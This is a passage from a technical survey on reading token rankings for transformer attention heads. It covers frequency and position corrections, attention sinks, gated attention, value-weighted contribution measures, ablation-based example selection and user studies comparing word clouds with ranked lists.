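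Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version in *AhaKV*, assuming that the numbers in the query and key vectors are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. All weights in a row then have the same expected value, even though the actual weights differ, and the expected total attention a token receives falls at each later position. The paper focuses on saving memory. During text generation, a model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens, and some methods delete those of the tokens with the lowest total attention. In a 3,600-token text, one such method applied to a head in LLaMA2 disproportionately deleted tokens after position 1,500.

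To correct the totals, a researcher can divide them by what the even head would give. For "Ann fed her cat", the results are:

| Key token | Even head | Example head | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 2.08 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| fed | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| her | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| cat | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

"Ann" stays first, but its lead over "fed" shrinks from a factor of 2.6 to 1.3. For a vocabulary token with many occurrences, the researcher adds up the expected amounts before dividing:

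$$\text{Corrected}(t) = \frac{\text{Total}(t)}{\sum_{j:\,x_j=t}E_j}$$

The sum runs over the token's occurrences in all texts. The resulting ratio is lift with the expected attention in place of the number of occurrences, and adding *k* to the numerator and denominator still smooths it. The correction can be large. If the one-off name is the second token in its 50-token text, the even head would give it 3.50 units of attention, so its lift of 4 becomes a ratio of 1.14.

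Summing before dividing also limits the effect of extreme ratios near the end of a text. If the last of 1,000 tokens gives half its attention to itself, its ratio is 500, and one such case would dominate an average of ratios.

Other memory-saving methods offer alternatives:

- *KVpop* (2026) has an option that divides the attention a token receives by the number of later query tokens that can attend to it. This removes only part of the advantage. If the count includes the token itself, the even head's four tokens still score from 0.52 down to 0.25, because early rows have larger weights.
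- Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AccKV*, also multiply each weight by the number of tokens in its row. This gives every token a score of exactly 1 when attention is even.
- Gu and colleagues add up attention only from the most recent query tokens, so that every token before them has the same number of weights in its total.
- *Compactor* (2025) removes the restriction to earlier tokens and recalculates attention over the whole text. This also produces weights that the model never uses when it generates text.

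The even head is a poor baseline for a head that attends to nearby tokens. A previous-token head gives almost every token about one unit of attention, regardless of position. Dividing by the even head's amounts would introduce a bias towards late tokens. In a 1,000-token text, the second token would score 0.15 and the 900th would score 9.4. Such heads are not unusual. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that GPT-2's first layer favours nearby tokens regardless of what they are.

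A safer baseline is the head's average attention at each position, calculated over many texts of the same length. It adapts to both local heads and heads that spread their attention widely. But it hides any token that always occurs in the same place, such as a start-of-text marker, because the token and its position then have the same average.

### Heads that respond to rarity

Some heads attend to tokens because they are rare, so frequency-corrected rankings have to be interpreted differently for these heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French. In each model, one head in the first encoder layer had much more influence on the translation than the others in that layer. This head attended to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

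For the model trained on film and television subtitles, they tested sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common. The head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of these sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In a subtitle of average length (8 tokens), a token picked at random would be one of the two rarest 25% of the time. In models trained on longer sentences, averaging 24 tokens, the head gave its largest weight to one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of cases, compared with about 8% by chance.

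The head of GPT-Neo 125M whose attention has a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency appears to do something similar. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* identified it while looking for the parts of the model involved in reciting training text. The paper hypothesises that the model uses a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. The correlation is so strong partly because it is calculated from attention pooled by frequency rank, which averages out the variation between individual tokens.

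In an invented example of a head of this kind, 20,000 rare vocabulary entries occur five times each in a corpus of a million tokens and together receive 70% of the attention. Each entry receives 35 units of attention in total and has a lift of 7. "The" occurs 50,000 times with a lift of 0.33, so its total is about 16,700. The raw ranking therefore starts with "the" and other common words, which tend to receive less attention from the head than their frequency would predict.

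Ranking by lift puts the rare tokens on top, but there are 20,000 of them with nothing in common except rarity. The first ten might include a surname, a chemical and a piece of computer code, which a reader could easily mistake for the noise that unsmoothed lift produces. Smoothing with *k* = 5 lowers the rare tokens' scores from 7 to 4, and a minimum count of ten would remove them all.

A better test is to group tokens into frequency bands and calculate the lift of each band. In the example, the rare band contains 100,000 occurrences, so its lift of 7 can't be due to a small sample. For GPT-2, each token's vocabulary number gives a rough check even without a corpus, since rarer tokens tend to have higher numbers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between vocabulary number and frequency.

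Later work gives qualified support for the existence of such heads. Kamoda and colleagues isolated the part of each attention score in GPT-2's first layer that depends only on the key token's identity. Its rank correlation with token frequency was −0.68 for head 7 and −0.31 for head 1. Head 7 was also the best in its layer at linking the pieces of split words, such as "iens" to "sap" in "sapiens", so a head that prefers rare tokens may also have a more specific function.

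Token frequency can also affect heads whose task is unrelated to it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Niu and colleagues in which induction heads copied rare tokens less well than common ones, although the task was the same for both.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found no special attention pattern for rare tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89 and were about equally concentrated. However, Liu examined heads near the output and tested whether attention sends rare tokens to specialised neurons. The heads that favour rare tokens in GPT-Neo, GPT-2 and the translation models are all in early layers.

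## Attention that has little effect on the output

The corrections in the previous section adjust for how often and where a token occurs, but they still treat every unit of attention as equally important. A head can give most of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, in which case the token adds almost nothing to the head's output. A ranking for such a head can be misleading about what the head does, even if it reports the attention weights accurately.

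### Separators and punctuation in BERT

BERT's input has a classification token at the start of a text and a separator after each part. Clark and colleagues measured attention to these tokens on 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, each pair at most 128 tokens long, and found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Evenly spread attention would have given two separators in a 128-token input about 1/64 of the total. Early heads often attended more to the classification token, and heads in the last layers attended more to periods and commas.

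Clark and colleagues thought that attending to the separator is more likely a "no-op", which lets a head do nothing when its function doesn't apply, than a way to read information the separator has collected about the whole segment. A separator collecting that information should attend widely, but separators gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. The no-op explanation also fits head 10 of layer 8, where direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator.

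They tested the idea with gradients, which estimate how much the model's prediction error would change if one attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, attention to the separator becomes high but its gradients become very small, so slightly changing that attention would barely affect the output. Ranking tokens by the total attention they receive from the direct-object head would probably put the separator first and the verbs that reveal the head's function further down.

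### Attention sinks in causal models

In causal models, the first token usually has the same role as the separator. A token that receives much attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and add the condition that a sink must carry little information. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

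This attention can make up most of the total. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B gave almost 80% of its attention to the start-of-text token in a typical prompt. Each token distributes one unit of attention, so at that rate the other 999 tokens in a 1,000-token text would share about 200 of the 1,000 units. They also found that the start-of-text token received an average weight above 0.8 in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

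One way to detect sinks automatically is to flag any token whose total attention exceeds the average by some large factor. Su and colleagues give 1,000 as an example. For a single head, the average total is 1, so a token would need more than 1,000 units to be flagged, which is impossible in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

GPT-2 poses an extra problem for token rankings because its sink depends on position. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 extracts of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of an extract gave the first position an average weight of 0.563, about 16 times an even share. Setting the first token's embedding (the vector that represents its identity) to zero left the weight almost unchanged, at 0.561. Replacing the first position's positional vector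 with the second's reduced the weight to 0.017.

If GPT-2 runs without a start-of-text marker, the sink's attention goes to whichever ordinary word opens each text. Suppose a name occurs once in the corpus, as the first word of a 1,000-token text. If the name received the same 0.563 share of attention from every token in that text, it would collect about 560 units, and its score would still be 94 after smoothing with *k* = 5.

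### Why softmax encourages sinks

Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Its output is close to zero only if the value vectors it attends to are short or cancel out. A head can therefore have little effect on the output by putting most of its attention on one token with a short value vector. The first position works well for this in a causal model because every later token can attend to it.

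*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need an attention sink to solve one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a marked trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If it attended to ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions, their value vectors would have to be almost zero to keep the output at zero, and the model then couldn't reproduce their average at the trigger. A one-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore give nearly all its attention to the first token at every non-trigger position. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions.

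Ran-Milo also proved that a model can solve the task without a sink if it uses ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. In experiments, trained softmax models developed strong sinks, but ReLU models did not.

Heads in real models show similar behaviour. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when one has just occurred, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. In their example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2-7B, documented by Guo and colleagues in 2024, that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. A ranking for that head from an encyclopaedic corpus would mostly show what it attends to when inactive.

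Barbero and colleagues also propose a broader benefit. Repeated attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors hard to tell apart. Sinks slow the mixing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt from "greatest" to "best" affected other tokens' vectors much more when the researchers removed the start token. Removing a token the model relies on may also damage the model in other ways, so this experiment alone is weak evidence. Their training runs are stronger evidence. Models of about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens, and much stronger sinks when trained on longer texts, although all the models reached similar prediction error.

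These training runs are also relevant to preparing a corpus. In models trained with a start token always in first position, 91% of heads had a sink there. Leaving the token out when running such a model cut this to 0.05% but raised its prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. A ranking made that way would be free of the sink because the model was no longer working properly. Models trained without a fixed start token formed a sink on whatever token came first.

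### What creates the sink inside a model

In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink to an interaction between three components. The first layer's feedforward network turns the first position's positional vector into one with a few very large values. The key matrices of later heads respond strongly to those values and produce key vectors that match the query bias, a constant vector that each head adds to all its queries. Because the bias is the same for every query, it draws attention to the first position from every token. Setting the bias to zero lowered the sink's average weight from 0.563 to 0.251.

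Large values appear in other models too. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer in the layer where the sink emerges. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the extreme values appear abruptly in a single layer.

That timing suggests a causal link but doesn't establish one. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each component of the GPT-2 mechanism is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. Sinks probably have no universal cause, so a researcher has to check where they are in each new model.

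### Gated attention

Some newer designs give a head another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here *Y* is the weighted sum of value vectors, *X* is the current token's vector and *W<sub>θ</sub>* is a learned matrix. The function σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. When the gate is near 0, the head's output for the current token is also close to 0, regardless of which tokens the head attended to.

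In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model also predicted text slightly better. Other versions of the gate show which properties matter:

| Design | First token's share of attention | Typical largest internal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
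| Gate on the value vectors only | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate works best when it is specific to the head, depends on the query token and can close almost completely. Gating only the value vectors removed most of the extreme internal values but left much of the sink, so a sink doesn't require these extreme values.

A token ranking for a gated model should contain less sink attention. However, each row of attention weights still sums to 1 when the gate is nearly closed, and the average gate value in the best design was only 0.116. Unless the researcher multiplies each row by its gate value, query tokens for which the head outputs almost nothing count as much in the ranking as those for which it is fully active.

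### Measuring contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that takes the value vectors into account. Write *h<sub>j</sub>* for the vector that enters the head at position *j*. The head's output for query token *i* is:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h_j) = (h_jW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The function *f* converts *h<sub>j</sub>* into a value vector and then applies the head's output matrix, so *f*(*h<sub>j</sub>*) is what position *j* would add to the residual stream if it received all the attention. Its actual contribution is this vector multiplied by the attention weight, and the measure is the length of the result:

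$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(h_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(h_j)\|$$

In this invented example, a query token gives a weight of 0.8 to the start token and 0.2 to "Paris":

| Key token | Attention weight | Length of *f* | Contribution | Share of contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start token | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Paris | 0.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 75% |

"Paris" receives a quarter as much attention as the start token but contributes three times as much.

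In one BERT head, the longest transformed vector was 13 times as long as the shortest, though lengths in most heads varied far less. Kobayashi and colleagues used the Wikipedia data from Clark and colleagues' study and found that the separator contributed little to the output despite its large weights. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so higher weights on separators tended to go with shorter vectors. These results support the no-op explanation.

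Common words also had short value vectors. Averaged over all heads, a word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT therefore limits the influence of common words mainly through their value vectors, so these words rank lower by contribution than by attention weight, even before any correction for frequency.

A token score based on this measure takes little extra work, because the length of *f*(*h<sub>j</sub>*) is the same for every query token. The program multiplies each column's total by one number:

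$$\text{Contribution}(t) = \sum_x\;\sum_{j:\,x_j=t}\|f(h_j)\|\sum_{i\ge j}\alpha_{ij}(x)$$

The measure ignores direction. If two key tokens make contributions of size 1.2 in opposite directions, the contributions cancel out, yet each token scores 1.2. The measure also stops at the head's output, so it doesn't show whether later layers use that output.

The length of a head's output can also show that the head does very little. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares 12 scores for inactivity and finds that, on average, more than 12% of heads were inactive. Ablating them in specific contexts kept accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original. In three model families, scores based on the average length of a head's output found inactive heads that scores based only on attention weights missed.

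### Dropping, renormalising or weighting

A researcher who wants a readable list has three main options. The simplest is to drop the sinks and rank the remaining tokens. The second is to also rescale each row after dropping the sinks, so that the remaining weights sum to 1. The third is to keep every token and weight its attention by its contribution to the output.

To see how they differ, suppose a head has only two query tokens. The first gives 0.98 of its attention to the start token and 0.02 to "of". The second gives 0.10 to the start token, 0.60 to "Paris" and 0.30 to "of". The transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 for the start token, 6 for "Paris" and 2 for "of".

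| Key token | Total attention | After dropping | After dropping and renormalising | Weighted by contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start token | 1.08 | – | – | 0.54 |
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 3.60 |
| of | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.33 | 0.64 |

Renormalising puts "of" first because it scales the first query token's weight of 0.02 up to 1. The head was at rest there, so that small weight may be meaningless. If a head is usually at rest, weights like this could make up the whole list.

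Renormalising is more useful for looking at a single text. *Opening the Black Box* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2023) used it on a version of BERT trained to solve nested arithmetic problems. Hiding the special tokens made it possible to see numbers attending to the operators that applied to them, such as "MAX" or "MIN". A researcher could also use renormalising for token scores, after first excluding rows where most of the attention goes to a sink.

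Dropping without renormalising keeps those rows small, but it requires a list of what to drop. In GPT-2 the list should specify the first position, since deleting a vocabulary entry such as "The" would also remove its occurrences elsewhere. Su and colleagues report that delimiters and words with little meaning can also act as sinks. The more of these a researcher deletes, the greater the risk of deleting tokens that matter to what a head does. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) describes a head that helps a small language model close brackets and quotation marks, and that mostly attends to the opening mark. If punctuation were dropped, the head's token ranking would show only what it attends to when it isn't helping to close them.

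Weighting by contribution would keep the opening bracket on the list if its transformed vector is long enough. But a token with a short vector can still matter if later layers are sensitive to the vector's direction, and the score would rank that token too low. A contribution ranking also reflects more than attention, since it combines where the head attends with how much it copies.

Dropping the sink from the list hides how often the head is inactive, and ranking tokens by contribution can obscure this too. The sink's share of attention is worth printing next to the list, because a list based on 5% of a head's attention should be read differently from one based on 90%.

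### Whether attention explains a prediction

Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They compared each word's weight with how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. The rank correlation was only about 0.3 on film reviews, and between 0.05 and 0.14 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

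They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". An alternative set emphasised "was", and the model classified the review as negative with the same confidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would produce them. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked almost as well as learned ones, so rearranging the weights on those datasets could prove little. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

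Their most relevant experiment for token rankings used the recurrent network's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the simpler network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.75 with these weights, 0.70 when it learned its own, and 0.40 with equal weights. The recurrent network's weights therefore contained information about which words mattered that was useful outside the original model.

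This is a good reason to use token rankings for forming hypotheses. The weak correlations, which neither side disputes, are an equally good reason not to assume that the top tokens are the ones that most affect predictions. (The exact figures may not carry over to transformers, where many heads act together.)

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a language model sometimes produces a word after being told not to. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The overall amount of attention did not separate failure from success, although averaging over heads and layers could hide a difference in a few heads.

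### Choosing examples by ablation

Another approach is to first find where a head affects predictions, then look at its attention there. Wang and colleagues did this for all 16 heads of a two-layer language model without feedforward networks. They ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with its average. From 100,000 training samples, they kept the 1,000 positions where the error in predicting the next token increased most. At each position, they noted the current token, the next token and the token that received the head's largest attention weight, and checked whether these fitted a known pattern.

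For head 5 in the second layer, 98% of the selected positions involved closing a bracket, quotation mark or similar pair. Head 3 in the same layer helped complete pairs of words such as "neither … nor" and "most … ever", and the automatic check recognised 43% of its positions. The method also separated two induction heads, one of which was more involved in repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, as in computer code.

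Attention sinks are less of a problem here because removing a head usually matters little at positions where it was already doing nothing. However, replacing a head's output with its average can itself cause an error at positions where the head normally outputs zero.

A head's attention at the selected positions doesn't always explain its effect on the output. Ablating head 7 in the first layer harmed many of the same bracket predictions as ablating head 5 in the second, but head 7's attention was spread over many tokens. Further experiments suggested that by the end of training head 7 mainly supplied information to heads in the second layer. A list of its most attended tokens would not show that role, even if the examples were perfectly chosen.

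The method also takes a lot of compute, since each head needs its own run over the sample. That is easy for 16 heads but much harder for the 16,128 in Llama 3.1 405B. The 1,000 worst-affected positions show where a head matters most, which may differ greatly from its typical behaviour. Wang and colleagues labelled each head by the pattern that explained the largest share of its positions, even if that share was small, and inspected the rest by hand.

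For a head that already looks interesting, a researcher could count the most attended tokens at the selected positions and compare that list with one from ordinary text. If a comma leads both lists, it probably has a role in the head's function, and deleting all punctuation would be a mistake. If it leads only the list from ordinary text, it is more likely to be a sink. (Replacing the head with a short program, which a later section describes, is a stricter test of what the head does.)

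## What readers learn from word clouds and ranked lists

Researchers usually present token scores as a ranked list or a word cloud. Both can show the same tokens and scores, but people read them at different speeds and make different mistakes with each. Almost all the experiments comparing them used website tags, keywords or topics.

### Making a word cloud

To make a word cloud, a program selects words, usually those with the highest scores. It converts each score to a font size and places the words one by one so that they don't overlap. Wordle, a popular web tool, searches along a spiral for free space and can fit small words inside the gaps of large letters. *Evaluating Visual Representations for Topic Understanding* (Smith, Lee and colleagues, 2017) used a program that shrank words that were too big for the canvas, so a long word could appear smaller than its score warranted.

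The choice of scale has a large effect on the picture. Suppose four tokens have lifts of 16, 4, 2 and 1, and the largest is 64 pixels high:

| Lift | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 23 | 28 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The linear scale makes font size proportional to the score, which leaves the last token too small to read. Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017), in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, describe linear scaling as typical of designs like Wordle. The logarithmic scale starts at 16 pixels and adds 12 for each doubling of the lift.

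*Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds* (2022) points out that readers tend to compare the areas of words, while most programs scale their height. Doubling the height of a word quadruples its area. On the linear scale, the token with a lift of 16 covers 256 times the area of an equally long token with a lift of 1. The square-root scale reduces this to 16 times, which matches the ratio of their lifts. The logarithmic scale keeps the small tokens readable but understates the gap at the top, where a lift four times as high gives only about 2.6 times the area.

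Many programs also stretch the scores to fill a fixed range of sizes. With a range of 16 to 64 pixels, lifts of 1.04, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 would get almost exactly the sizes in the logarithmic column. A head with almost no preferences would then look as selective as one with very strong preferences, unless the cloud also included the numbers.

### Words that look too big

Area also depends on the word. At the same font size, "interpretability" covers far more of the page than "in", so it can seem more important. *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* (Alexander, Chang and colleagues, 2018) measured this bias in 12 online experiments with 301 people. In most of them, participants saw a cloud with two highlighted words and had to click the one in the larger font. The fonts often differed by only 1 to 4 pixels, at a size of about 20.

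People were surprisingly good at judging which of two words had the larger font. In the experiments on word length, average accuracy was mostly near or above 90%, but it fell when the longer word had a slightly smaller font. When both fonts were the same size, participants chose the longer word 59% of the time. Letters that stick up or hang down, such as "h" and "g", had a stronger effect than length. Participants chose made-up words full of such letters over words without them 67% of the time.

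The length bias seems to come from a word's width rather than its number of letters. Eight-letter words that differed in width still produced the bias, while words of equal width that differed by three letters did not. Alexander and colleagues removed the bias by putting each word in a coloured box whose size depended only on the font size, though they admitted the result was less attractive.

Finding the largest word in a whole cloud, which is closer to what someone does when looking for a head's top token, was harder than comparing two highlighted words, especially when four other words were nearly as large. Across the experiments, accuracy stopped improving once the fonts differed by 20 to 25%. A square-root scale keeps areas proportional to scores, but it makes similar scores harder to tell apart because a 20% difference in font size requires a 44% difference in score. A ranked list avoids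 this problem because the order of the tokens is explicit.

Position and colour can mislead too. In a standard cloud, a word's position depends mainly on where there was room for it, and its colour is often arbitrary. *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs* (Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 4,306 Wordle users. About half didn't understand what font size meant, and many thought the arbitrary colours had a meaning.

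Readers' confusion about colour is understandable, because colour carries information in some word clouds. Hicke, Goenka and Alexander (2022), in *Word Clouds in the Wild*, surveyed clouds in journalism and the digital humanities and found that font size, colour and placement were the main ways of representing data. A token cloud therefore needs a key, even if only to explain that the colours are decorative.

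### Finding words and comparing scores

Halvey and Keane (2007), in *An Assessment of Tag Presentation Techniques*, timed 62 people, mostly computer science students, as they looked for a named country among ten. They took 2.89 seconds on average with alphabetical lists and 2.94 with an alphabetical cloud. Without alphabetical order, they took 3.20 to 3.24 seconds with the lists and 3.41 with the cloud. Alphabetical order therefore affected search time more than the choice between a list and a cloud.

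Font size also affected search time. In the clouds, participants took 2.75 seconds to find countries in the largest of three font sizes and 3.55 seconds to find those in the smallest. Halvey and Keane assigned the sizes at random, but in a token cloud larger words have higher scores, so a reader would probably find high-scoring words quickly and notice lower-ranked ones more slowly.

Felix and colleagues separated the effect of layout from that of how scores are shown. They arranged words in rows, columns or a cloud, and showed the scores with font size, colour intensity, bars or circles. In the first study, 60 people saw 24 words and estimated how much larger one word's score was than another's. Estimates were more accurate with bars and circles than with font size or colour intensity, and bars in columns worked best.

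Another 60 people then searched for a given word among 50 in random order. This time, they found the word about 1.2 seconds faster with font size and colour intensity than with bars and circles. The advantage came mostly from words with large or medium scores and almost disappeared for words with small ones. People also found words at the top left about 1.6 seconds sooner than words at the bottom right.

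The results on comparing scores are probably more relevant to interpreting heads than those on finding words. A researcher can use a search function to check whether "Paris" is on a list, but can't reliably tell from font size whether its lift is 3 or 1.2, and that difference greatly affects what the word suggests about the head.

### Working out a theme

When people had to work out what a set of words had in common, the way the words were displayed often made little difference. Felix and colleagues gave 150 people 10 seconds to match a set of 24 words to one of four medical specialties. No display, including a control that printed the words' scores as numbers, had a clear advantage.

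In the last study by Felix and colleagues, another 150 people looked at words from negative reviews of doctors for 30 seconds and then described the problems they had noticed. The words covered four topics, such as waiting times and money, mixed with generic and irrelevant words. Plain words with no scores worked at least as well as the other displays. However, an unplanned comparison showed that people mentioned a topic more often when its words had high scores, which made them more prominent. If the same is true of attention heads, readers of a word cloud could easily overlook the weaker functions of a polysemantic head, which has several unrelated functions.

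Smith and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to labelling heads. They took 50 topics from a model of 7,156 *New York Times* articles and displayed each one as a list, a list with bars, a word cloud or a network that linked words often found side by side. The 589 participants wrote labels and sentences describing the topics. A different group then saw the titles of each topic's main articles and picked the best and worst labels.

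The four displays led to labels of similar quality, but they took different amounts of time. These are the average times in seconds for writing a label and a sentence:

| Display | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| List with bars | 58.4 | 58.7 | 60.7 |
| Word cloud | 52.7 | 49.4 | 68.4 |
| Network | 55.0 | 55.6 | 77.9 |

Readers were as fast with the word cloud as with the list when the displays showed 5 or 10 words, but with 20 words they were significantly faster with the list than with any other display. They took no longer with a 20-word list than with a 5-word one, so there is little reason to keep a token ranking very short.

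The slower displays had some advantages. The network made phrases such as "jazz singer" visible, and 29% of the labels that contained a common phrase came from it, compared with 22% from the list. For the 13 least coherent topics, labels from lists with bars received the most votes for best label, but Smith and colleagues didn't report a significance test for that comparison. They suggest that bars may help people make sense of poor topics, which would be useful for the many heads whose top tokens have no obvious theme.

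Of the 3,212 labels, 71% contained at least one of the displayed words, and people used high-ranking words more often than low-ranking ones. If people label attention heads in the same way, the choice between ranking words by total attention and by lift could affect the label more than the choice between a list and a cloud.

### When grouping helps

Hearst and colleagues found much larger differences between displays. They showed people 25 words, five as clues to each of five categories. The clues for "restaurant", for example, were "menu", "waiter", "dishes", "tablecloth" and "bill". Participants had 15 seconds to name as many categories as they could.

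In the first experiment, 57 people named 1.37 fewer categories on average from a Wordle cloud than from columns that each contained one category. In the second, 53 people named an average of 1.54 categories from a black cloud, 2.83 from a cloud with a different colour for each category and 3.42 from coloured columns. A third experiment, with 48 people, included a coloured cloud that placed related words together. People named an average of 3.32 categories from this cloud and 3.45 from columns, a difference that could be due to chance.

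Eye tracking with ten other people suggests why. In columns with a single font size, their gaze moved to a word in the same category 2.3 times as often as to a word in a different category. In the cloud, the ratio was 0.24. Random movement would give 0.2, because each word had 4 others in its category and 20 outside it, so gaze in the cloud was close to random.

These results fit those of Smith and colleagues, whose participants saw one topic at a time and so had no themes to separate. The last study by Felix and colleagues mixed several topics, but none of its layouts grouped the words by topic. The choice of display seems to matter most when a set of words has several themes and the layout can separate them.

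That makes grouping attractive for polysemantic heads, but Hearst and colleagues used clearly distinct categories and mostly grouped the words by hand. Nobody knows the right groups for an unfamiliar head, so grouping its tokens by meaning involves guessing. If a head attends to whatever follows a comma, a program could still sort its top tokens into animals, cities and foods, which would make a positional head look like one that responds to meaning. The ranked list should therefore come first, with grouping as an option. Readers may also need an explanation of grouped word clouds. In *StoryGem* (2025), 8 of 22 students, most of them specialising in information visualisation, had never heard of word clouds that group words by meaning.

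### From topics to attention heads

None of these experiments involved attention heads, so applying their results to heads is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for basic perception, since people presumably judge the size of the word "Paris" the same way whether its score comes from a topic or a head. It is much less safe for finding themes. Most people can recognise a topic such as baseball from its words, but a head may respond to position, grammar or repetition, and its top tokens may then have no shared meaning.

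Smith and colleagues could also check labels against the articles in each topic. A label that looks good may still be wrong about what an attention head does. A fast display could even be harmful if it helps people settle on the wrong label sooner.

Published word clouds for single heads are rare. One example is in *SANVis* (2019), a tool that lets the user select a head. It groups words with similar query vectors and words with similar key vectors, then draws a cloud of the most frequent words in a chosen group. Colour represents part of speech. For one head, the clouds suggest that verbs such as "is" and "are" attend to nouns such as "world" and "life". Font size shows how often a word occurs in its group, so a large word hasn't necessarily received much attention.

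There appears to be no published user study of word clouds for attention heads. A simple one would use heads whose functions are known, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. Half the participants would see clouds and half ranked lists, and the researchers would count how many in each group described the heads correctly. Including some heads with no clear function would show whether either display leads people to see themes that aren't there.

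### Tokens that are hard to display

The experiments mostly used whole, meaningful words, but real token lists are much messier. McCormick (2025) used BERT's parameters, in a method the next section explains, to find the vocabulary entries that best matched one head's pattern for the word "couch". The top three were special markers, and most of the rest were pieces such as "##rricular", "##fully" and "##ostal", where the hash signs show that a piece continues a word. Printing a common full word beside each piece, such as "curricular" beside "##rricular", makes these lists easier to read.

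The tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space look identical in a word cloud, so a reader might see the same word twice in different sizes. Showing the space as a visible symbol such as "␣" solves this.

Another solution is to merge the two versions, but the program has to add up their attention and occurrences before it calculates the lift. Suppose "␣Paris" occurs 90 times with a lift of 3, and "Paris" occurs 10 times with a lift of 13. Together they have 270 + 130 = 400 units of attention over 100 occurrences, which gives a lift of 4, whereas averaging the two lifts would give 8.

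Scoring each version of a word separately can also reveal patterns that merging them would hide. "Paris" without a leading space often comes at the start of a line or text, so its high lift may reflect an attention sink. Similarly, if "The", "It" and "He" have high scores while "the", "it" and "he" have low ones, the head may be attending to the beginnings of sentences.

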